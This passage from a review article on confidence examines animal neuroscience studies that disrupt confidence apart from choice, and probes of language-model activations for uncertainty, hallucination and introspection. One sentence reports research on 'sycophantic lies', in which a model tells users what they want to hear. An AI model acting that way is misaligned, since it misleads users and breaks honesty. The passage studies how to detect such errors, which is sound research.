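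This combination rules out several more ordinary explanations. A rat with a poorer sense of smell would have made more mistakes, and a less motivated rat would have waited less after every choice. A noisier sense of time would weaken the link between waiting and being right, but it would not bring the average waits after right and wrong choices closer together. The sample is small, partly because the infusion tubes missed their target in five of the nine rats that had surgery. Those five served as a control. In three, the tubes lay too far to the side and the drug had no effect. In the other two, the drug also reached the piriform cortex, which processes smells, and accuracy fell.

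The average wait alone is not enough to distinguish confidence from patience. Stolyarova, Rakhshan and colleagues (2019), in *Contributions of anterior cingulate cortex and basolateral amygdala to decision confidence*, trained rats to judge whether a striped patch under visual noise was horizontal or vertical, and again measured how long the rats waited. The researchers introduced an artificial receptor into one of two brain areas, then silenced neurons there with a drug that acts on the receptor. Silencing the basolateral amygdala shortened the waits by 4.6 seconds on average, about equally for clear and noisy patches. Silencing the anterior cingulate cortex lengthened the waits by 3.5 seconds on average, and the waits no longer depended on how clear the patch was. Neither treatment changed accuracy significantly.

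The rats without a working amygdala became impatient but still waited longer after seeing a clear patch, while those without a working anterior cingulate no longer made that adjustment. From the average waits alone, an experimenter might have concluded that both treatments altered confidence, in opposite directions. Waiting time was also a fairly rough measure of confidence. At a given level of clarity, longer waits went with only slightly better accuracy (the highest correlation was 0.19). These rats also waited longer after mistakes about clear patches than after mistakes about noisy ones, whereas Lak's rats waited less after mistakes about easy odours. Their waiting may partly have tracked how clear the patch looked, the same kind of confound as obscurity in questions about people.

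In monkeys, the main evidence that confidence can be disrupted without affecting accuracy comes from the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus closely linked to the visual cortex. Komura and colleagues (2013), in *Responses of pulvinar neurons reflect a subject's confidence in visual categorization*, found neurons there whose activity tracked confidence. When they silenced the area, the monkeys opted out more often, but their categorisations were as accurate as before. Lak and colleagues object that the monkeys may have become less attentive or less willing to take risks.

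*Dorsal pulvinar inactivation leads to spatial selection bias without perceptual deficit* (2024) reports that silencing the dorsal pulvinar on one side of the brain made two macaques less inclined to choose targets on the opposite side, though they could distinguish colours about as well as before. A monkey that avoids some targets may opt out more or less often for reasons unrelated to confidence. The pulvinar result is therefore harder to interpret than the one from the orbitofrontal cortex, where the rats' waiting times after right and wrong choices changed in opposite directions.

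The orbitofrontal cortex's contribution is also unclear. Lak and colleagues think it may compute confidence, but more likely receives it from other areas that compute choice and confidence together. In *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to context-dependent timing under ambiguity* (2026), Marmur, Rajabi and colleagues had mice listen for a change in a sound. In some blocks of trials the sounds were a less reliable guide to reward, and the mice learned to respond later in those blocks. Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex weakened this adjustment and produced more responses that looked like lapses. The area may therefore help adapt timing to any kind of reliability, including confidence in a past choice.

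In *Behavior- and Modality-General Representation of Confidence in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, Masset, Ott and colleagues argue that a confidence signal able to support metacognition should be independent of the source of the evidence and guide several kinds of behaviour. Their recordings suggest that orbitofrontal neurons meet both criteria. To test this causally, researchers would have to silence the area and check whether all of those behaviours become less sensitive to confidence.

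The best-known human result of this kind has not replicated well. Rounis and colleagues (2010) applied magnetic pulses through the scalp to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area associated with judging one's own performance. They adjusted the difficulty of a visual task to keep accuracy constant, and found that people's ratings of how clearly they had seen the stimulus became less predictive of whether their answers were correct. Bor and colleagues (2017) found no such impairment in two experiments, except when they included participants whose data they had judged unsuitable for the analysis. Excluding participants makes a small effect harder to detect, so the effect may still exist, but the original finding is weak evidence that confidence can be disrupted separately from accuracy. *Human perceptual and metacognitive decision-making rely on distinct brain networks* (2022) cites other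 studies in which people's confidence changed but their ability to tell stimuli apart did not.

### When choice and confidence move together

Fetsch and colleagues found a quite different pattern when they stimulated the middle temporal area (MT) and its neighbour MST. Neurons there respond most to motion in a preferred direction, and nearby neurons usually prefer similar directions. Two monkeys performed the dot task with the sure bet while the experimenters passed a weak current through an electrode on half of the trials. The experiment covered 63 sites and 53,134 trials.

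The current made the monkeys take the sure bet slightly less often. If it had simply confused them, they would have taken it more often. When the stimulated neurons preferred rightward motion, the monkeys chose "right" more often. They also took the sure bet less often when the dots were moving right, and more often when the dots were moving left. The results were much the same in separate sessions where the experimenters added some rightward dots to the display instead. Across the 63 sites, the shift in the monkeys' choices and the shift in their sure bets had a correlation of 0.87.

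The researchers also fitted a model in which noisy evidence accumulates until the display ends or the total reaches a bound. The sign of the total determines which direction the monkey chooses, and the monkey takes the sure bet if the odds of being right, given this total and the time taken, fall below a fixed level. They fitted the model to trials without stimulation, then used only the sure bets on stimulated trials to estimate how much evidence and noise the current had added. With these estimates, the model predicted the directions the monkeys chose on stimulated trials. The researchers kept the model's rule for turning evidence into confidence the same with and without the current, so the good fit suggests that stimulation acted on the evidence alone.

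The task could reveal a loss of confidence, because the monkeys were able and willing to take the sure bet more often. At eight sites, the experimenters raised the current about tenfold, which activated neurons with many different preferred directions. The monkeys became less accurate and took the sure bet on 49% of trials instead of 45%.

The effects differ because the disturbances act at different points in the process:

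```
                     → choice
stimulus → evidence
                     → confidence → waiting, opting out
```

Changing the evidence alters both the choice and the confidence. Stimulating MT therefore changes an animal's confidence much as changing the stimulus would, so this does not show that MT represents confidence. If confidence changes and choices do not, the disturbance probably acted somewhere on the lower branch. The same reasoning applies to language models. A steering vector that makes a model switch its answer and state higher confidence may only have strengthened the evidence for the new answer.

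The word "probably" is needed because added noise can change confidence with little effect on accuracy, even without separate branches. Suppose the evidence on each trial is a number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 1. The subject answers according to the number's sign and is more confident the further the number is from zero. The subject is then right 58% of the time. If the standard deviation rises to 1.3 and the subject doesn't adjust for this, accuracy drops only to 56%, but the average distance from zero grows by nearly 30%, so confidence rises.

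*The influence of evidence volatility on choice, reaction time and confidence* (2016) tested this idea by making the motion of the dots more variable. Humans and monkeys became more confident, including on displays where their accuracy hardly fell. Such noise would also explain why weak stimulation of MT slightly reduced the number of sure bets. But it should make animals wait longer and opt out less, so it does not explain why average waits stayed the same in Lak's rats or why Komura's monkeys opted out more.

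### First-order and second-order accounts

On a first-order account, the same evidence determines both a choice and the confidence in it. On a second-order account, confidence comes from partly separate evidence and knowledge of the choice made. Fleming and Daw (2017) formulated both as Bayesian models, which differ most clearly in how they treat mistakes. With two options, first-order confidence cannot fall below 50%, because a subject whose evidence favoured the other option would have chosen it.

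Second-order confidence can fall below 50%, as it does when a person suspects they have made a mistake. Suppose someone's choices are correct 84% of the time, so that having chosen "left" is itself evidence for left, at odds of about 5.3 to 1. An independent sample of evidence then favours right at 7.4 to 1. The combined odds of left to right are 5.3 to 7.4, so their confidence that they chose correctly is 5.3/(5.3 + 7.4), or 42%.

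People notice their own mistakes without being told, especially when they have answered in a hurry. This counts against the simplest first-order account, though a modified version can explain it. Yeung and Summerfield describe an experiment by Resulaj and colleagues in which people moved a handle towards one of two targets to report which way some dots were moving. The dots vanished as soon as the hand began to move, but people sometimes switched targets partway, more often from the wrong target to the correct one than the reverse. Their brains were presumably still processing the last dots when the movement began. If evidence keeps accumulating after a choice, a single stream of it can produce confidence in that choice below 50%.

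The accounts make these predictions about disturbances:

| What the disturbance changes | First-order account | Second-order account |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from which both choice and confidence derive | Both shift together | Both shift together |
| Evidence used only for the choice | No such evidence exists | Choices shift, and confidence in the altered choices is low |
| Evidence used only for confidence | No such evidence exists | Confidence changes and choices do not |
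| The link from confidence to behaviour | Waits or bets track accuracy less well, and choices do not change | The same |

Stimulating MT shifted both choices and confidence, but both accounts predict this result. MT lies early in visual processing, so even separate streams of evidence about motion would probably both draw on it. Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex changed how long the animals waited but not what they chose. This fits the second-order account, but also a first-order account in which the area merely passes confidence on to behaviour. The most informative experiment would alter only the evidence used for the choice, then check whether the animal gives up early on the choices that the experimenter has changed. A first-order account could not easily explain why the animal gave up early on exactly those choices.

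### When a disturbance has no effect

Neurons can carry information that later brain areas don't use. Cicmil and Krug (2015), in *Playing the electric light orchestra*, give an example from depth perception. The offset between the images shown to the two eyes normally signals depth. If light and dark are reversed in one image, some neurons in the visual cortex still respond consistently to the offset, but the viewer sees no coherent depth.

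LIP may be a similar case. Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, recorded from MT and LIP while monkeys judged the direction of motion, and then silenced each area with muscimol. To measure how well a neuron's activity predicted choices, they compared trials with identical stimuli and computed, in effect, an AUROC for telling one choice from the other. LIP activity predicted choices better, with an average of 0.70 compared with 0.54 in MT. Yet silencing MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5%, while silencing LIP reduced it by 3.7%, which was not statistically significant.

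The result from LIP has at least three possible explanations. The drug may not have worked, LIP may play no causal role in these decisions, or other areas may have taken over its role. Katz and colleagues could rule out the first, because their electrodes showed that the neurons had stopped firing. The monkeys also chose targets on the affected side about 9% less often in a separate task, where they could look at either of two remembered targets.

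They also looked for signs of compensation, but performance did not dip early and then recover, either within a session or across sessions. In six further sessions they placed both targets on the same side, so that the LIP in the other half of the brain would help little, and silencing still had no clear effect. They accept that LIP might work alongside other areas that can do the same job. They also did not offer a sure bet, so the monkeys might have decided equally well but become worse at judging their own decisions. The experiment therefore did not test whether the LIP activity that Kiani and Shadlen found to correlate with sure bets also influences them.

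Compensation can happen too quickly for such checks to detect. *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* (Fetsch, Odean and colleagues, 2018) made small clusters of MT neurons sensitive to red light and suppressed them with a laser on half of the trials. At first the monkeys chose the neurons' preferred direction less often, and their sure bets shifted to match, the reverse of the effect of electrical stimulation. In the ten longest sessions, the shift over the first 500 trials was equivalent to changing the coherence by 3.5 percentage points for choices and 3.8 for sure bets. After that, it was 0.7 points for choices and close to zero for sure bets. The laser was still working in the later trials, when it reduced the neurons' firing by 40%, compared with 28% in the early ones.

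The effect also depended on how long the display lasted. On displays shorter than about 350 milliseconds, choices shifted by 4.7 points and sure bets by 5.7, but on longer displays both shifts were below one point. The lengths came in random order, so the monkey could not tell at the start of a trial whether the display would be short or long. The laser suppressed the neurons' early activity equally on short and long displays. The researchers suggest that later brain areas detect something abnormal in the suppressed neurons within a few tenths of a second and begin to rely on other sources. The monkeys probably did not learn to do this from reward, because they earned about 4% more on laser trials than on the others.

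Most individual sessions showed no reliable effect when the researchers analysed each session as a whole, even though few neuroscientists doubt that MT matters for judging motion. A null result such as the one from LIP is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Muscimol silences an area for a whole session, and any rapid compensation would already have happened by the first decision. Still, the monkeys could not compensate for the loss of MT under the same drug. If they did compensate for the loss of LIP, other areas must have been able to do its work almost as well.

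### When a disturbance breaks something else

Temporarily silencing a brain area can also impair a skill that an animal can perform without that area. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. When the team silenced part of the motor cortex with muscimol, five trained rats performed the task very badly. But other rats had performed normally 5 to 10 days after surgeons permanently destroyed a much larger part of the motor cortex. Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* reports that the team discovered the discrepancy by chance, after accidentally damaging one rat's motor cortex during an injection. They decided to destroy that part of it completely, and ten days later, with no practice in between, the rat could still do the task.

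The team could trace the cause in zebra finches. An area called Nif sends signals to another area, HVC, which generates the timing of the bird's song. Temporarily silencing Nif made adult birds sing unstructured babble like that of young birds. When the researchers destroyed Nif instead, the birds didn't sing for two days, then sang normally. Recordings showed that HVC's activity changed abruptly when it lost its input from Nif and recovered over the next few days, along with the song. The initial change was greater when the researchers had destroyed more of Nif. HVC could produce the song without Nif, but it needed time to adjust to the missing input.

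The effect of silencing the orbitofrontal cortex might have a similar explanation. Some other area may compute the rats' confidence, and the sudden loss of orbitofrontal input may disrupt it. Lak's rats had normal accuracy and movement times, so the disruption was not general, but it could have been confined to whatever area controls waiting. Researchers could test this by recording from the areas that receive orbitofrontal signals, or by permanently destroying the orbitofrontal cortex and testing the rats after a few days without practice. If the deficit persisted, temporary shock could not be the cause, but if it disappeared, the result would be ambiguous, because a brain can also recover by reassigning the work to other areas.

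### Rules for interpreting a disturbance

These experiments support several rules for testing whether a signal in a brain or a model represents confidence and affects behaviour:

- Decide in advance what kind of change to expect. Removing a confidence signal should make reports worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, whereas pushing it upwards should raise confidence on every question. A uniform drop after silencing therefore suggests impatience or caution. A uniform rise after stimulation is ambiguous, and it takes a second behaviour, such as a bet against one's own answer, to interpret it.
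- If the answers change as well, find a change in the input that alters them by the same amount. The disturbance has acted on confidence separately only if its effect on confidence differs from that of the altered input.
- Don't choose where to intervene, or guess how large the effect will be, from the accuracy of a decoder alone. By that standard LIP would have seemed more important than MT.
- Accept a null result only if the disturbance demonstrably reached its target, and look for effects that appear early and then fade.
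- After a positive result, examine the parts of the system that receive input from the disturbed one. If their activity has become abnormal in ways unrelated to confidence, the change in behaviour may come from them.

Some of this is easier in a language model. Researchers can run the same question with and without an intervention, and a model with fixed weights does not learn to compensate from one question to the next. But its later layers can still compensate within a single run, and an intervention can disturb computations unrelated to confidence.

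## What can probes of a model's activations show?

Most of the evidence that language models represent uncertainty comes from probes. Like the decoders trained on recordings from LIP, probes cannot show that a system uses the information they detect. It is also doubtful whether this information is about the model rather than the question. If it is about the question, any other reader of the question could have it too.

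### Building a correctness probe

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, predicted whether a model would answer correctly before it had written anything. They proceeded as follows:

1. They put 60,000 questions from TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset, to each of six models, always taking the likeliest token so that a question had only one possible answer.
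2. They compared the answers with the reference answers and labelled each one right or wrong.
3. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of the question, at every second layer in small models and every fourth in large ones.
4. At each layer they averaged the activations for questions the model got right (μ₁) and for those it got wrong (μ₀), and took the difference, w = μ₁ − μ₀, as the direction.
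5. They set aside 10,000 questions for choosing the layer with the highest AUROC, which usually lay in the second half of the model.
6. They tested the direction on trivia questions they had not used for training, then on quite different questions.

The score of a new question with activations h is its position along the direction, measured from the midpoint between the two averages:

score(h) = (h − ½(μ₀ + μ₁)) · w / |w|

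Many researchers fit a logistic regression or a small neural network instead. The choice seems to matter little. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) found that linear and non-linear probes had nearly identical AUROCs at every layer. Probes also don't need much data. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got good results with 160 questions, and results with 2,560 were as good as with the full training set.

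The choice of token matters more. A probe at the end of the question can use only the question and whatever the model recalled while reading it. A probe at the end of the answer can also use the answer, including any flaw a well-informed reader would notice.

### Where the method came from

Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict from a question alone whether they would know the answer. Burns and colleagues (2022) looked for truth in activations without labels, by searching for a direction that gives opposite values to a statement and its negation. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a classifier on the activations of models reading statements labelled true or false. Only the target in Kadavath and colleagues' study depends on the model, since a statement's truth is the same whichever model reads it.

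In *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), Kossen and colleagues trained linear probes to predict another target, semantic entropy, from the activations of a single run. Semantic entropy measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. As *OpenHalDet* (2026) describes the calculation, one samples several answers, groups those that imply each other, adds up the weights in each group and takes the entropy over the groups. If seven of ten equally weighted answers mean Glasgow, two mean York and one means Liverpool, the semantic entropy is about 1.16 bits.

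Semantic entropy probes transferred to new tasks better than probes trained on correctness. One likely reason is that semantic entropy depends only on the model. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, a correctness probe is trained to classify its activations as an error, while a semantic entropy probe is trained to classify them as certain. Semantic entropy is the better proxy for uncertainty, though ambiguous questions can also raise it.

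### How well do probes predict errors?

The clearest results of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues came from Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model they tested. They compared the probe with the model's verbal confidence and with a predictor that used only the text of the question, in the form of an embedding (a vector summarising its meaning) from a separate OpenAI model. They trained both the probe and the text predictor on trivia alone. The AUROCs were:

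| Test questions | Probe | Question text only | Verbal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Countries of cities | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Maths word problems | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

The probe did well on kinds of factual questions it wasn't trained on, but no better than chance on word problems. Llama was the most favourable case for the probe. For the other five models, the text predictor beat the probe on trivia, and the probe did better only on other kinds of questions.

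In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) probed the same Llama model while it wrote long answers. They had Claude search the web and mark each name, date and citation as real or fabricated, then trained a linear probe to score every token. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 on long answers and 0.95 on trivia. It also reached 0.87 on medical questions and 0.86 on competition mathematics, neither of which was in the training data. Semantic entropy reached 0.71 on the long answers and 0.60 on the medical questions. However, at a threshold that flagged 10% of the genuine items in long answers, the probe caught only 65% of the fabricated ones. The labels were also imperfect, as a human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50.

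Timing is the most likely explanation for why Obeso's probe succeeded on mathematics and the earlier probe failed. Obeso's probe scored the activations while the model worked through the problem, and took the highest score anywhere in the solution. The earlier probe had to predict the outcome before the model started on the problem, when there may have been no mistake to detect yet. This explanation is a guess, because the two teams also used different mathematics datasets.

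### Transfer between datasets

Other attempts to transfer a probe between datasets have gone much worse. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Across eight models, their AUROC was between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets and between 0.18 and 0.47 on a fourth, HaluEval, where they ranked wrong answers above right ones more often than not. New probes trained on HaluEval reached 0.99, along a direction almost perpendicular to that of the TruthfulQA probes.

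An AUROC far below 0.5 means that the direction carries information, but with the wrong sign. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) gives an extreme example. By the fourth layer, a probe trained on simple statements separated true from false almost perfectly. In layers 4 to 10, however, it got almost all negated statements wrong. It handled both kinds only in the middle layers. The early layers may register whether the words in a sentence belong together. "Paris is not in Germany" is true, but Paris and Germany don't belong together, so a probe that had learned this would classify the sentence as false.

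A probe trained on one dataset can fail on others even if the model has a universal truth signal, because the probe may rely on a clue specific to that dataset that works equally well there. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) therefore goes too far in concluding from failures of this kind that models have no such signal. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that Llama-3.3-70B probes trained on other kinds of falsehood missed sycophantic lies, in which the model tells users what they want to hear, but a probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each of them.

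A probe trained on all the datasets may be combining clues specific to each one. A stronger test is to train it on several datasets and test it on one that was held out. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) did this with three question-answering datasets and Qwen3 models. Neither a linear probe nor a more elaborate one transferred reliably, and both did clearly better than chance only when the held-out dataset was TriviaQA.

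The best evidence of source invariance is for a signal shared by several kinds of short factual question. The evidence that the same signal covers reasoning is mixed, and transfer fails often enough that nobody should assume it without testing.

### Why decoding is weak evidence

A probe with enough parameters can learn a task itself, even if the model doesn't represent the answer. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed checking for this with a control task, which involves giving every word an arbitrary label and training the same kind of probe to predict it. No model represents arbitrary labels, so a probe that succeeds must have memorised them. This worry is not very serious for a probe that learns a single direction from a few hundred trivia questions and then works on questions about cities and medals.

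A more serious problem is that the model may not use the information a probe decodes. Ravichander and colleagues (2021) showed that models encode properties of a sentence that their task does not require. Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed properties from the activations and tested whether the model's predictions changed. How easily a probe could decode a property was a poor guide to how much the predictions depended on it.

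The input itself may also give the answer away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each probe with a floor, which is the score that simple features of the input can achieve, and a ceiling, which is the best score anyone could achieve from the full input. The useful figure is the share of the gap that the probe covers:

share = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg applied this to published probes for truth. On sentences comparing two numbers, a predictor that only counted short strings of letters and words was right 97 to 99% of the time, so a probe's success on those sentences shows very little. However, when Garg trained the same predictor on the number sentences and tested it on Spanish translations, it was right 49% of the time. The published probes were right up to 97% of the time on that test, which the wording cannot explain.

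Correctness probes do less well in a comparison of this kind. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, fed questions to a language model with only 23 million parameters, which is too small to know many facts, and used its summary of each question to predict the errors of LLaMA-3-8B. The AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets. Seo and colleagues traced part of this to three features of the data:

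- Topic: a model that is good at science and poor at history will make most of its errors on history questions.
- Form: a model that guesses will be right half the time on a yes/no question and almost never on an open one.
- Faulty labels: one dataset lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so a model that answers "mathematics" counts as wrong.

Length can be another, if a model writes more on the problems it gets wrong.

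On ParaRel, a dataset of simple facts, a probe of LLaMA's activations reached an AUROC of 0.89 and the text predictor reached 0.83. When Seo and colleagues arranged the data so that no topic appeared in both training and testing, the probe fell to 0.70 and the text predictor to 0.58. By Garg's formula, with a ceiling of 1, the probe closed about 35% of the gap between the text predictor and the ceiling before the change, and 30% after it. Most of the drop in the probe's score therefore came from removing topic as a clue, and by this measure the activations still added nearly as much to the text as before. The probe's share of the uncertainty signal is probably higher than these figures, because even a perfect reading of the model's confidence would not reach an AUROC of 1.

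### Familiarity and false associations

Activations also reflect how familiar a subject is. *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query* (2024) found that a probe predicted with 80% accuracy whether a query had appeared in a model's training data. Familiarity is a confound because it predicts many real errors, so a probe that appears to detect uncertainty might only be detecting obscurity.

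Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, sorted wrong answers by how the model produced them. They had LLaMA-3-8B complete 12,293 sentences, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". For each wrong answer, they stopped attention from carrying information about the subject (here, Obama) to the end of the sentence and measured how much the output changed. If it changed a lot, the model had relied on something it had learned about the subject. "Chicago" would be such an error, because Obama's name often occurs with Chicago's. If the output changed little, the model had made a guess that had little to do with the subject.

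The probes easily distinguished the guesses from correct answers, with AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.93, but did much worse with the false associations, at 0.58 to 0.69. The popularity of the subject, measured by visits to its Wikipedia page, gave an AUROC of 0.87 for the guesses and 0.48 for the false associations. The probability the model assigned to its answer gave AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.49, respectively.

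Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activations reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. This is strong evidence against calling these probes truth detectors, but much weaker evidence against the idea that models represent uncertainty. A person who sincerely believes that Obama was born in Chicago is not uncertain about it, so a probe of uncertainty should miss errors of this kind.

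But familiarity predicts the same pattern. Page visits are only a rough measure of how familiar a name is to the model, yet they reach 0.87 on the guesses, so a probe could reach 0.93 by detecting only familiarity. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a probe whose results are ambiguous in the same way. It gave its highest scores to questions about people such as Darwin and Einstein, and its lowest to questions that a model answered with "I don't know". They suggest that the direction represents confidence, which is possible, but fame would produce the same ranking. They had also labelled "I don't know" as a wrong answer during training, which lowered the scores of such questions.

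### Comparing answers to the same question

*LUMOS* (2026) controls for question difficulty by training its probe on one right and one wrong answer to every question, so difficulty cannot help the probe predict which answer is right. But the model may not have written both answers, so the probe may learn to judge answers in general instead of detecting the model's uncertainty about its own.

*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) controls for problem difficulty by sampling several attempts at each problem and measuring how often the probe scores a successful attempt higher than a failed attempt at the same problem. A probe that detected only difficulty would get 0.5 on this measure, however well it did across problems.

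*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* examines a model that had written 48 tokens of its reasoning and not yet stated an answer. A probe of these tokens' activations predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a simple classifier that used the words. A language model fine-tuned to make the prediction from the same words did about as well as the probe, so the activations had no clear advantage over the text across questions. The activations still helped when comparing two answers to the same question. The test set contained only 45 wrong answers, too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely.

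### Is the signal about the model itself?

If a probe detects something about a particular model, that model's activations should predict its errors better than another model's activations do. The fair test is to train a new probe on the second model's activations, using the first model's errors as labels. *CHORD* (2026) instead moved trained probes between three models of about 8 billion parameters, and accuracy fell to nearly chance. This is not a fair test because each model has its own coordinates, so a direction learned in one has no particular meaning in another.

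In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) gave the same questions to models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and trained probes on each model's activations to predict every model's errors. Across all the questions, a model's own activations did not consistently predict its errors better than another model's activations did. Gemma's activations were usually the best outside source for predicting the Llama and Qwen models' errors.

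Ashuach and colleagues saw that this result could hide a real advantage for a model's own activations. The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, so a signal about Gemma's own success would also predict Llama's. They therefore tested the same probes, without retraining them, only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own activations now predicted its success on factual questions better than the other model's did. When a larger Qwen model was also used to predict the errors, the advantage for the three original models was 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC. It first appeared between a quarter and two fifths of the way through the network. There was no advantage in mathematics at any depth.

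The choice of test questions exaggerates the difference somewhat. On questions where the two models disagree, a signal that Gemma will succeed is a signal that Llama will fail. A probe that learned to treat the two models' signals as equivalent is misled there, so the gap includes the harm from Gemma's signal as well as the benefit of Llama's. The gap still shows that at least one of the models carries information specific to itself, but it is unclear what that information is. Ashuach and colleagues found that the names and nouns in a factual question, without its grammar, retained much of the predictive power. The advantage could therefore come from how familiar each model is with those words, which depends on its training text.

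Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, reach a more sceptical conclusion. They fine-tuned Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether Llama would answer a multiple-choice question correctly, without showing them its response. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. But Llama answers about 78% of these questions correctly, so always predicting success would have done about as well. These two figures therefore provide little evidence about self-knowledge.

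Their stronger evidence comes from a Qwen model with only 8 billion parameters, which they trained on the past successes and failures of eight models. When shown Llama3-70B's answers, it predicted their correctness with an AUROC 0.265 higher than Llama's own log-probability confidence did. That is a large margin, but Qwen was trained for this task and Llama was not. The result shows that another model can predict Llama's errors well, but it doesn't rule out that Llama has private information about them.

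Showing the predictor an answer also changes the task, because a model can check an answer it didn't write against its own knowledge. Obeso and colleagues had each of five models read the others' text. They used a version of their probe that also makes small adjustments to the model, and its AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own text. Larger models were better detectors, as expected if they were checking facts. *Grounding Probes* (2026) also detects errors using models that did not write the text, with AUROCs from 0.64 to 0.94 on a new dataset. However, those errors are claims that a source document does not support.

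These comparisons suggest that most of what a typical probe detects is information any capable reader can get from the question or the answer. For factual recall, the probe also detects a small amount of information available only inside the model, and this is the most relevant to whether models represent their own uncertainty.

### Having information and having access to it

A model could contain private information about its errors without being able to report it. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) define introspection as a process that gives information about internal states more reliably than any process available to a third party that takes as little computation. They asked models to judge their own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly they choose tokens. Models judged their own temperature no better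 than they judged other models' temperatures. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) adds that an outside model can infer the temperature equally well from the prompt and the text.

Temperature is an odd test case for confidence, though, because it acts on the logits after the last layer, so no activation records it directly. At most, a model could detect that its text contains many tokens it had given a low probability. Models compute confidence, if they have it, inside the network, so a model could have good access to its confidence even if it couldn't detect its temperature.

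Binder and colleagues (2025) obtained a positive result with a different task. According to *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), a model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) points out that the advantage held only on simple tasks. A review of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

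There is also evidence that models contain information they do not report. In work on error correction, Kumaran and colleagues probed a model's activations just after it answered and could predict which of its mistakes it would correct. Neither the model's verbal confidence nor its judgment of whether the answer was right predicted this. A probe can therefore detect information that a model doesn't express, but it cannot show whether the model is unable to express it or just doesn't do so when asked in the usual way.

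### When the correct uncertainty is known

The difficulties so far all come from using errors as a stand-in for uncertainty. In the code-driven approach, researchers instead use an artificial setting where they can calculate exactly how uncertain an ideal observer would be, and look for that quantity in the activations.

Imagine a hidden switch that is at A or B and prints a digit at each step. At A it prints 0 with probability 80%, and at B with probability 30%. After each digit, it stays where it is with probability 90%. An observer who sees only the digits starts out with 50% on each position. If the first digit is 0, the probability that the switch was at A rises to 0.40/0.55, or 73%, and once we allow for a possible move, the probability that it is at A now is 68%. The entropy has fallen from 1 bit to 0.90. In general, if bᵢ is the probability of hidden state i, and the next token is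 x, the new probabilities are

b′ⱼ ∝ Σᵢ bᵢ P(x, j | i),

where P(x, j | i) is the probability that the process, when in state i, prints x and moves to j. The full set of probabilities is the observer's belief state.

In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), Shai and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the next token in sequences from processes of this type. One process, called Mess3, has three hidden states, so each belief state is a point in a triangle. Each new token moves the point, and the points it can reach form a fractal. The researchers recorded the residual stream at every position and fitted a linear map from the activations to the exact belief states. The mapped points closely reproduced the fractal, although the transformer had received only the tokens during training, not the hidden states or the belief states.

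In another example, from Garg's experiments, the probe's target is itself a measure of uncertainty. Each input lists the results of several studies of one effect, along with the sampling variance σᵢ² of each. The true effect also varies between studies, with a variance τ² that the transformer has to infer from how much the results differ. The best estimate of the overall effect weights each study by 1/(σᵢ² + τ²). The sum of these weights is the precision of the estimate, so a low sum means high uncertainty. Linear and non-linear probes each accounted for 64% of the variation in the logarithm of this sum. The sampling variances alone accounted for 1%, and the best possible prediction from the whole input would have accounted for 82%. The transformer must therefore have inferred much about τ².

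Garg then tested the transformers on data in which sampling noise was a larger part of the total. The probe's score fell from 64% to 40%, but the ceiling also fell, from 82% to 47%, so the probe still recovered about as large a share of what was available. The transformers' estimates, however, became much worse. Their error had been within 3% of that of an ideal estimator that knows τ², and was now 2.1 to 2.6 times as large. Some of that increase was unavoidable, since the transformers had less information about τ² than before, but a probe alone would not have revealed how much worse the estimates had become.

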